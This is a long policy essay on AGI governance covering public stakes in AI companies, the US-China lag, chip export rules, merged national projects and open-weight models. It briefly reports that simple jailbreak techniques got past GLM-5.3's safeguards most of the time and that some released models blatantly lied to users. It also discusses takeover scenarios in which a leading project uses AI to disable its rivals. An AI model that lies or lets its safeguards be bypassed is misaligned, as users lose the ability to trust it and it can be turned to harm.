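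The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes keeping development in companies and spreading their shares around the world. In one example, a company sells shares with one, ten or 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, while the others might go only to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI. Even rival governments could invest, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. The United States would regulate the company and could halt work on more advanced models, but would promise not to nationalise the company or impose special punitive taxes. The company would put data centres in several countries to make seizure harder. Bostrom's model lets the host government buy shares, so OpenAI's offer is compatible with it, but Sanders's tax is not.

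Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than nationalisation, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the United States. He compares the two using Gini coefficients, which run from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). The coefficient for nationalisation is about 0.96 even if all Americans benefit equally, and he guesses 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. The difference is small, and it could disappear if founders kept most of the votes, as Anthropic's founders plan to. Bostrom argues more persuasively that investors abroad would have less reason to race against a company they partly owned, though he doesn't expect this to make China give up its own projects.

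### Can an owner regulate well?

The main objection to public stakes is that a government which profits from a company will regulate it badly. It might approve a dangerous model because a delay would lower the share price, or be harsher on competitors in which it has no stake. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that the government would have a reason never to let the companies fail. Sanders's bill bars the fund from rescuing them, but Congress could still use other money to do so.

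The larger the government's stake in an AI company, the greater its conflict of interest as both regulator and shareholder. The government already takes 21 per cent of a company's taxable profit through corporation tax. Owning 5 per cent of what remains would raise its total interest to about 25 per cent, while owning half would raise it to about 60 per cent. A small stake therefore adds little to the existing conflict. Shares do make the conflict more visible, because their price reacts to a blocked release within minutes, long before tax receipts change. Once households receive a yearly payment from the shares, voters may also resent a regulator whose decisions reduce it.

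The usual response to concerns about government ownership is to propose putting non-voting shares in an independent fund. This would stop officials from running the companies through their boards, and would separate the people who manage the shares from those who write the rules. The financial interest would remain, because the president and Congress would still oversee the regulator and take the credit for the payments. Giving up votes would also remove the one advantage an owner has over an ordinary regulator, a say inside the company before it makes a decision.

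By contrast, Sanders's bill explicitly allows the government's directors to put public safety and other goals ahead of profit, and protects them from lawsuits when they do. This is a real safeguard, but safety is only one of five unranked goals, alongside worker welfare, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The American Action Forum worries that directors with the same instructions would coordinate supposedly competing companies. The bill forbids such coordination, so the commission could be breaking the rule if it voted to delay dangerous models at OpenAI and Anthropic together. If it delayed only one company's models, the other would pull ahead. The bill might therefore prevent the industry-wide slowdown that Sanders wants it to make possible.

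Bostrom's model also has a conflict of interest. He wants powerful people in many countries to own shares so that they will defend the company against seizure, but the shares would also give them a reason to oppose a halt that lowered the share price. He relies on the American government to order such a halt, but many of its officials, donors and voters would be shareholders.

A better protection is to let the fund sell its AI shares. Alaska's fund invests oil money in a wide range of shares, so its dividends don't depend on how a few oil companies perform. A fund that gradually exchanged its AI shares for a broad portfolio would still pass on some of the industry's wealth, and its payments would fall less when a regulator blocked a model. But it would lose its shareholder votes as it sold. Whether the government should hold or sell its shares depends on their purpose. A speaker in the Council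 on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* asked whether the government's stakes are meant to protect national security or to build a fund for households.

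## China's developers and the lead a merged American project might hold

The usual argument for merging America's AI developers is that the United States has to stay ahead of China. A merger would help it do so only if pooling the companies' chips saved more time than the reorganisation took. China could also respond by speeding up its own development.

### How the Chinese state takes part

China's leading developers are competing companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) each train their own models, and there is no public evidence that Beijing has merged them or started a single national project to build AGI. Beijing supports and directs them without owning them, an approach The Cairo Review calls "state steering".

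The Chinese state helps AI developers with money and infrastructure. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion, slightly less than OpenAI expected to spend on research computing that year. The agency that supervises China's central state-owned companies is pushing them to invest in computing, and the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan covers government purchases of computing services, chip leasing and the testing of models. China also has plenty of electricity. The Next Web (2026), reporting on Stanford University's AI Index, says that China's power stations have always been able to supply at least 80 per cent more than peak demand. The American grid has been underfunded for decades and may hold AI back.

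The Chinese government's help for AI developers comes with control over them. The Communist Party has its own channels into private companies, and regulators can use cybersecurity reviews and data rules to make companies comply. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would tighten control if developers came to rely on foreign ownership structures or overseas data centres in ways it could not accept.

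American AI companies seem to be closer to their government in military work than Chinese ones are to theirs. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that China's AI developers are deeply involved in its military industry, whereas Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China.

Merging the Chinese developers would be hard even for Beijing. It would have to buy out or override private shareholders, including people who bought MiniMax and Z.ai shares in Hong Kong. Engineers would have to make Nvidia and Huawei chips, which need different software, work together, and chips that the companies rent abroad would stay abroad. Beijing could get much of the benefit more simply by ordering state-owned data centres to serve one developer first. The Cairo Review predicts that it will try measures like this, along with stricter licensing and compulsory government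 access to models, before it takes over any company. A war over Taiwan might lead Beijing to take companies over, as might evidence that an American laboratory had crossed a dangerous capability threshold, which a successful American crash programme would provide.

### The gap in capability and computing

Estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from about two months to eight. The longest comes from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found the model about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

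In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release had "reset the AI race overnight". But K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models in hacking tests, according to the joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the model at least four months behind overall and more likely six.

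Raschka measures the lag from the date a closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. For Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag was 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November. It has since grown to three months, because it increases by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who estimated the lag | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
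| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, as Digital Watch reports | About 8 months |
| July | Kimi K3 | Mowshowitz | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 64 days |
| 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka | 93 days |

Timing explains part of the spread in these estimates, since the lag is shortest just after a Chinese release. The choice of test explains more of it. Mowshowitz thinks K3 is partly distilled and probably does better on benchmarks than in practical work. If so, a benchmark index understates the lag. All these estimates compare public models, and the American companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

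Percentages are harder to interpret. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 per cent in October, the lowest on record. On Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro scores 337 and the leading model 368, a difference of 8 per cent, which corresponds to three months. The scales differ, but a small difference in score can represent a substantial delay. Three to eight months seems a fair range for the American lead.

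The lead in computing power is much larger. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter that draws on Epoch AI, puts the United States' share of the world's frontier AI computing at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world total at the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips. If those percentages apply to that total, the United States has about 15 million and China three million.

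Chinese factories are unlikely to close that gap soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips.

### Chip controls and the November rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but the restrictions have not tightened every year. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes the conditions, which include testing by an American third party. In May BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences,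 wherever they are, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

A Chinese developer could still rent chips in someone else's data centre, in Malaysia for example. According to BIS (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November will prevent companies from getting round the existing restrictions through remote computing.

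Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips to have a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 30 per cent of peak speed, they would take about 14 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore covers any rental large enough for frontier training, and customers can't avoid it by dividing the work among linked data centres, because the rule counts their combined capacity.

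Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips. Morrison Foerster says BIS's legal position on these existing arrangements is open to dispute. The rule also extends licensing to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. Enforcement will matter a good deal, since Epoch AI finds that trade data are consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having reached China illegally through Malaysia.

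The effects on Chinese developers may be large. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation. The chip rule could delay the launch until 2027. Z.ai instead released a smaller model on 23 November, and says a new design lets that model match others three or four times its size.

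Slower releases would increase Moonshot's average lag behind the frontier. Suppose that every major Moonshot model is two months behind when it comes out, as K3.1 Pro was, and that the frontier moves at a steady pace. If Moonshot releases a major model every six months, its lag grows from two months to eight before the next one arrives, and averages five. If it releases one a year, the lag grows to 14 months and averages eight. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible lag of up to nine months. Other Chinese companies would release models in the meantime and keep the national gap smaller, unless the controls delayed them as well.

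### What pooling could add

Suppose that the largest American training run grows by a factor of g each year, and that a merged project could immediately carry out a run k times as large as any single company could. Without a merger, the leading company would reach that size anyway after t years, where gᵗ = k. The merger therefore brings the run forward by

t = ln k / ln g years.

If every developer uses the same share of its chips for training, k is one divided by the leading company's share of the pooled chips. It is three if the leader has a third of the pool, and five if five equal companies merge. Berg and Ho estimated in 2025 that pooling would multiply the largest project's computing power by four to five, so three is a more cautious figure. Epoch AI's latest estimate of g is fivefold growth a year, while Berg and Ho used fourfold. The table gives the gain in months, before and after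 subtracting a six-month merger delay.

| Pooling factor k | Gain at g = 5 | After the delay | Gain at g = 4 | After the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.2 | −0.8 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 8.2 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| 4.5 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 7.0 |

At the current growth rate, tripling the size of the largest training run through pooling would gain about eight months, and the delay would lose six, leaving a net gain of about two. A merger that multiplied the run's size by less than √5, or about 2.2, would lose time overall. The two months would add to any lead the United States already had, so a lead of three to eight months would become roughly five to ten. In the Moonshot example, slower releases added three months to the average lag without any merger.

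Under the formula, pooling is also worth more when growth is slow, because the leading company would then take longer to reach the same size alone. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Training runs can't keep growing twice as fast as that. If their growth fell to 2.5 times a year, threefold pooling would be worth 14 months, or eight after subtracting the delay.

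The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the government could get hold of the chips. Developers rent many of theirs, and Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American cloud companies owned 71 per cent of the AI computing power Epoch could trace at the end of 2025. Merging OpenAI with Anthropic without those companies' cooperation would produce a large research staff with doubtful access to data centres. But Epoch AI also finds that frontier developers use only a minority of the world's AI computing power, so a government that also took chips from other customers could raise k well above five.

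It also assumes that the size of the largest run determines how good a model is. Better algorithms matter too, and they shorten the time pooling saves. If they tripled what each operation achieves every year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year, and the leading company could make up a threefold difference in under five months, less than the merger delay. The merged project might recover some of this by combining the companies' secret methods, since each has probably found improvements the others lack. But most of that benefit would come at the start, and nobody outside the companies can say how large it is.

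The six-month delay is a guess, and it applies if research stops completely during the merger. If research continued at half speed, the delay would be three months. A merger that went to court could take much longer.

Forethought argues that a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and, without competitors, less innovative. If the project advanced 10 per cent more slowly than the separate companies would have, it would lose a tenth of a month every month and use up a gain of 2.2 months in 22 months. If it were 20 per cent slower, the gain would be gone in 11 months.

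China could respond by merging its own developers. The same formula would apply, because k depends on how evenly a country's chips are divided among its companies, not on how many chips it has. If China also tripled its largest run but needed only three months to reorganise, it would gain about five months while America gained two, and the American lead would shrink. But with 15 per cent of the world's computing power against America's 75, a merged Chinese project would still be a fifth the size of a merged American one, a gap of one year if computing power grows fivefold annually. Forethought thinks an American merger might also provoke China to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

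Theft of the model's weights could erase the lead almost immediately. A single project would have fewer systems to protect, and more money and government help to protect them. Forethought also expects it to attract more serious attacks, possibly before its defences were ready, and doesn't know whether these would outweigh the security benefits. If China stole the weights, it would still need chips to run the model and would have to train the next one itself, so the United States would keep its advantage in computing power. But if the stolen model could already do AI research, China would also gain a share of America's future progress.

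### When months could be decisive

A five-month lead might be decisive in AI, though in most industries it would only be helpful. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) explains why. A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" when it is far enough ahead to dominate the world completely. Whether the leader gets one depends on its distance from the next project and on the length of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

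In past races over military and space technology, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, but it tested a thermonuclear device only nine months after the first American one. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a leader with that kind of lead would probably finish before anyone else began. If it lasts decades, several projects would go through it at about the same time. Either outcome is possible if it lasts months or a few years, so the extra two months from pooling are most likely to matter in that case.

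A constant lead in time can also become a growing lead in ability. If AI made research ten times as fast, five months would bring as much progress as about four years at the old pace. The leading developers are openly preparing for this kind of acceleration. The Cairo Review describes an essay that Anthropic published in June 2026 on how close models are to improving themselves without people. It concludes that this stage may be less than a year away, though it expects a gradual process with no single starting point.

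Raschka finds that China's lag, measured at release, has been shrinking. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind when its weights came out in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. The lag should be growing if AI research assistance were already giving the leaders a compounding advantage. Followers can also use AI to speed up their own research, and can distil the leaders' models. But the shrinking lag is weaker evidence than it looks, because the most useful AI researcher might be a model that its developer hasn't released. Mowshowitz also warns that the months "are denser now", meaning that each contains more progress than it used to, so a shorter lag could represent as large a difference in ability as before.

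Physical bottlenecks are a good reason to expect a slower takeoff than in Bostrom's most extreme cases. AI can write code and propose experiments quickly, but the experiments still have to run on chips. If experiments take up half of all research time and AI makes everything else ten times as fast, research overall goes only 1.8 times as fast. Chips would then limit progress even more than they do now, which favours the United States with or without a merger.

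Outside the laboratory the delays are longer. A model might design a better missile in a day, but making it requires a new or converted factory, and soldiers have to learn to use it. Hacking is an exception because a model that finds flaws in an enemy's networks can do harm without a factory, so a lead of months could matter there first. Hacking is also where K3 fell clearly short in the British and American tests.

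Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy, also delays the effects of a lead, because companies and ministries need years to reorganise around AI. Beijing's "AI Plus" policy, which The Cairo Review describes as an effort to spread AI through industry, services, government and science, fits Chessen and Martell's view that wide use matters more than being first. Their view is a strong argument against the idea that the first country to reach AGI automatically wins the economic contest. It is a weaker argument against Bostrom's worst case, in which the leader uses its AI to disable its competitors before they can apply theirs.

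Forethought takes that danger seriously but thinks governments can prevent it. Outside overseers could watch how the leading project trains and uses its models. The law could require the project to sell cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell other developers the weights of any model trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, such a model would be about ten months behind, so the rule on weights would hardly affect a leader who was five months ahead. During a takeoff the rule would take effect much sooner, because the leader might multiply its effective compute tenfold in weeks, but a government running its own project would also be most reluctant to sell the weights then.

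## Open-weight models and post-training by others

Forethought wants the law to require a leading project to sell its older weights, but several developers already release their newest weights for free. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is the best-documented example of how much post-training can add to an existing base model.

### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek began with a base model it had already trained, DeepSeek-V3 Base, and set it problems whose answers a computer could check. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the method. For each problem the model writes a group of attempts. In mathematics, an attempt earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and nobody shows the model how to reason. An algorithm called GRPO then scores each attempt against the rest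 of its group:

score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose four of 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the right ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. DeepSeek's first trials, on models with 7 and 16 billion weights, brought no meaningful improvement, according to the company's longer paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

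The full-sized model's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training, well above the average for human entrants. The model also wrote longer answers, in which it increasingly checked and revised its work. But the answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek made the final R1 by alternating reinforcement learning with training on readable examples. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the examination, compared with 79.2 per cent for OpenAI's o1.

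Turning the base model into R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that pre-training the base model took 2.66 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.3 million at the same price, about 18 times as much. Neither figure covers salaries or earlier experiments. The base model may also have learned from OpenAI's models, because the web pages in its training data included many answers those models had written. DeepSeek says it did not add any deliberately.

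DeepSeek then trained six smaller open models, from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, on about 800,000 of R1's answers, most of them to reasoning problems. The smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9 per cent on the examination, three times the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen base with reinforcement learning instead of R1's answers, the resulting model scored only 47 per cent.

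Another team has since improved on that last result, taking the same Qwen base to 50 per cent with half as many training steps (*DAPO*, 2025). On three easier sets of mathematics problems, the DAPO model averaged 93.6 per cent, slightly better than the 91.4 per cent of a model distilled from R1, according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Distillation still looks like the quicker way to make a small model good at hard problems, but a team without a stronger model to copy can make large gains.

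### How far behind open models are now

On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed models at the start of December 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, which put it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 from June. Open models haven't caught up steadily. Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, closer than R1 or Kimi K3 at release.

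The gap looks wider in cybersecurity than on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, where Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compares models on a version of the index that covers only hacking and related skills. In October the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading models scored 171. Epoch AI warns that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

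Timing explains part of the difference between three months and six or seven, because Epoch AI published its cyber comparison before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested that model on simulated computer networks, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a closed model released in June, about five months before the Kimi weights. AISI concludes that the gap is still roughly what it was in July, four to seven months.

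The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, which can also end up in its training data. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, which the closed models did best.

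Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human. In that time, the tasks that closed models can complete become 1.74 times as long. Three months is therefore probably too short an estimate of the gap for practical work, and five or six months would be a safer estimate for hacking.

### A product built on someone else's base

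In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, released a coding model, Composer 2. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor started from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, continued pre-training it on code-heavy data, and then used reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the software its customers use. In May Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi base. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 ranked third on an index of coding agents and competed with GPT-5.5 at a lower price.

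Cursor has described the cost of its training as a share of computing, not in dollars. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* cites a Cursor vice president as saying that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports that Cursor's share rose to 85 per cent for Composer 2.5. If the Kimi base cost $5.6 million, the same as DeepSeek-V3, Cursor would have spent about $17 million on its own training for Composer 2 and $32 million for Composer 2.5. The true sums could be quite different, but Cursor clearly used several times as much computing as went into the base model it got for free.

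Building on an open model can also be very cheap. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, gives figures for a version of SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for South-East Asian languages. The developers adapted Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama model in about 76,000 chip-hours, which would cost some $150,000 at $2 an hour. Apertus, the Swiss public model of the same size, was trained from scratch and took about six million chip-hours. A government that mainly wants a model that works well in its own languages can save nearly 99 per cent of the computing by adapting an open one.

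### The case that open weights prevent concentration

The entry model used earlier for training costs gives a rough estimate of how many developers could compete if they all started from the same free base model. With a market size of $360 billion a year and a fixed cost of $40 billion a year per firm, two firms can break even. R1's post-training used 5 per cent of the combined computing for the base model and R1. If a free base model cut each firm's fixed cost to the same 5 per cent, or $2 billion a year, 12 firms could break even.

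Post-training has also advanced the open-weight frontier. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of Kimi K3. Its lag at release was about a month shorter than K3's. Moonshot did the post-training itself, but the K3 weights were already public, so another company with enough chips and skill could have tried.

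A state that merged all its developers would therefore still face competition from anyone who could adapt a downloaded model. To stop them, it would have to police much smaller training runs, by many more organisations, than a monopoly on pre-training would require.

But in the same model, with 12 firms in the market, each earns about $2.1 billion a year before fixed costs, just enough to pay for post-training. A firm that also paid the other $38 billion for the base would lose nearly all of that $38 billion, so it would give the base away only if it gained something that the model leaves out.

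### Who pays for the base

Moonshot had a practical reason to publish the weights of Kimi K3. Three days after unveiling the model in July, it stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). Once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 on their own chips and spread it much further than Moonshot could alone.

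Developers can publish a model's weights and still earn money from the model. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November, which gave the company nearly two weeks as the only seller. Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 was also part of a commercial partnership, although Cursor left Kimi out of its launch announcement and acknowledged using the model only after a developer found the name in Cursor's software.

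Hurting competitors may be another motive. On the day Moonshot unveiled K3, shares in Z.ai fell by 28 per cent and those in MiniMax by 16 per cent, according to TMTPost's *Kimi K3发布后，最慌的不是英伟达*, a Chinese trade article. The article suggests investors had realised how briefly a model company's lead might last. But the weights weren't out yet, so the arrival of a strong new competitor would explain the falls even if openness played no part. Both companies are also Chinese, which doesn't fit the idea of a coordinated national campaign against American developers.

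None of these motives is sure to last. A developer with plenty of chips would have less need for others to host its models, and one that caught up with the leaders might prefer to sell access. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that economics will shape the future of open models more than ability will, because investment depends on revenue. Governments could also intervene. Mozilla reports that Washington debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

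If the leading open developers stopped publishing, others would struggle to replace them, because none of the 16 notable open-weight releases that Mozilla examined included a full recipe for the training data. Public money could pay for new open models, as it did for Apertus, but training a frontier model would take far more than the six million chip-hours that Apertus used.

### The growing cost of post-training

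The estimate of 12 firms relies on R1's proportions, which are nearly two years old. The table repeats the calculation with Cursor's figures.

| Model | Share of total computing used after the base model | Fixed cost, if the full cost is 40 | Firms that break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 5% | 2 | 12 |
| Composer 2, March 2026 | About 75% | 30 | 2 |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | 85% | 34 | 2 |
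| No free base | 100% | 40 | 2 |

If a free base model saves a quarter of the cost of development, the market can support no more firms than it could without one. If Cursor's cost proportions are typical of developers near the frontier, open-weight models do much less to prevent concentration than one would expect from R1.

Cursor's figures may not be typical. Its share includes continued pre-training as well as reinforcement learning, and Cursor chose to spend that much. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a fully open American model, reports that pre-training still took most of the chip-hours. Post-training took about nine days, partly because the team had to run each stage several times to find good settings. MiniMax completed the reinforcement learning for its M1 model in three weeks for about $530,000, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*. But xAI's tenfold increase in reinforcement learning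 between Grok 3 and Grok 4 is consistent with Cursor's figures. Making a useful specialised model is therefore still cheap, but competing with the leaders is becoming expensive even when the base model is free.

Developers who post-train open-weight models face obstacles besides money. Interconnects suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, which someone who has only downloaded the weights doesn't have. Rush reports that better pre-training led to better results after reinforcement learning, so a developer with a superior secret base model would keep an advantage even over a competitor equally good at post-training.

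Cursor seems to have drawn that conclusion. Kimi's open weights had let it enter the market without a base model of its own, but it did not plan to depend on them for long. When it released Composer 2.5, Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

### The limits of distillation

Distillation takes less computing power than large-scale reinforcement learning, but all six models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored below R1 on the mathematics examination. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

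A leader can also try to stop others from copying its models. Z.ai's delay with GLM-5.5 is some evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic have had success with this. Technical defences look less reliable, as *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* finds that a developer can overcome them with further training of its own. Model answers that customers publish on the web also end up in other developers' ordinary training data, as the makers of DeepSeek-V3 found.

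The surest defence against distillation is to give outsiders no access to the model. Commercial developers can't do that without losing their income, but a secret government project could. Its competitors would then have to rely on their own reinforcement learning or on distilling the best model still on sale. That would slow them down, though the DAPO result suggests it wouldn't stop them.

### Consequences for a state project

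A state project that kept its weights and outputs secret could stop others from building on its work, but not on weights that are already public. It might also reduce the supply of American open models. If the government merged Amazon's AI developers into a secret project, there might be no successor to Ergo, and American companies that wanted a model to adapt would depend even more on Chinese models, which Cursor was already relying on in March.

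Competitors could publish their own weights to weaken the project. The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 a month after the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Chang (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that Moonshot said K3's performance approached Fable's, and that anyone could download and adapt the model from 27 July. The release shows how a foreign developer can offer a substitute when a government restricts its own country's models, though the timing doesn't show that Moonshot was responding to the withdrawal, and its shortage of chips is reason enough for the release.

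The damage would depend on how the project was funded. A project that paid for its chips by selling access would have to compete with a free model only a few months behind. A military project funded by Congress would have no sales to lose, though its budget might be harder to defend. A competitor that publishes its weights also makes them available to the state project, so publishing makes more sense for a developer that is behind than for one with secret advantages to protect.

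Withholding a dangerous model can still give defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws on its own. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone five months later. In the paper's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but Epoch AI's scores also place GLM-5.3 only slightly below Mythos Preview. A state project could expect a similar head start of a few months, which would be much more useful if it spent the time repairing software than if it simply kept the model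 secret.

Once weights are public, nobody can recall them. AISI points out that users can also remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't restore them on other people's computers. Guo and colleagues acknowledged the same danger when they described R1. A government can ban domestic companies from hosting a model, but it can't delete copies abroad.

A state may be able to limit who runs a very large open-weight model. K3.1 Pro has about three trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they need 1.5 terabytes of fast memory, or at least 19 H100 chips. Few individuals own that many, and a state that controls chip sales could make them harder to get. But this protection doesn't last long. In 2025, research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match a frontier model's performance within a year.

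A project that is unsure whether a model is safe to publish has good reason to wait, because it can release the weights later but cannot recall them once they are out. This permanence also protects people who rely on open models. If a later government wanted to reserve advanced AI for a single project, it could stop new releases, but companies and universities would still have the weights they had already downloaded.

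## One Western project or several

Forethought's Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one Western AGI project with several in 2024 and updated their analysis in 2025. They call development centralised when only one organisation does pre-training, either because the government has merged the companies or because it has shut down all but the leader. "Western" mostly means American, since they treat Google DeepMind as in effect a US company. They compare how hard developers would race, how well they would keep their secrets and how concentrated power would become. They think centralising would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They describe the work as a rough research note, and they are less confident in this conclusion than in the claim that nobody should feel sure a merger would be good.

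### Racing

A developer that fears a competitor will overtake it has a reason to cut safety work short. A single Western project would remove most of that pressure within the West. Hadshar and Davidson expect a smaller benefit than this suggests, because teams inside one project can still compete with each other and regulation could also restrain several separate companies. Competition also leads companies to examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

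Events since 2024 have weakened this part of their argument. In 2025, a reader commented below Forethought's analysis that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that customers used them anyway because they were so capable. Davidson agreed and said he had become more worried about racing. In 2026, the heads of the main AI companies asked for a slowdown and federal legislation, and the president refused. His refusal makes effective regulation less likely, but it is a poor argument for a merger because the same president would be in charge of the merged project.

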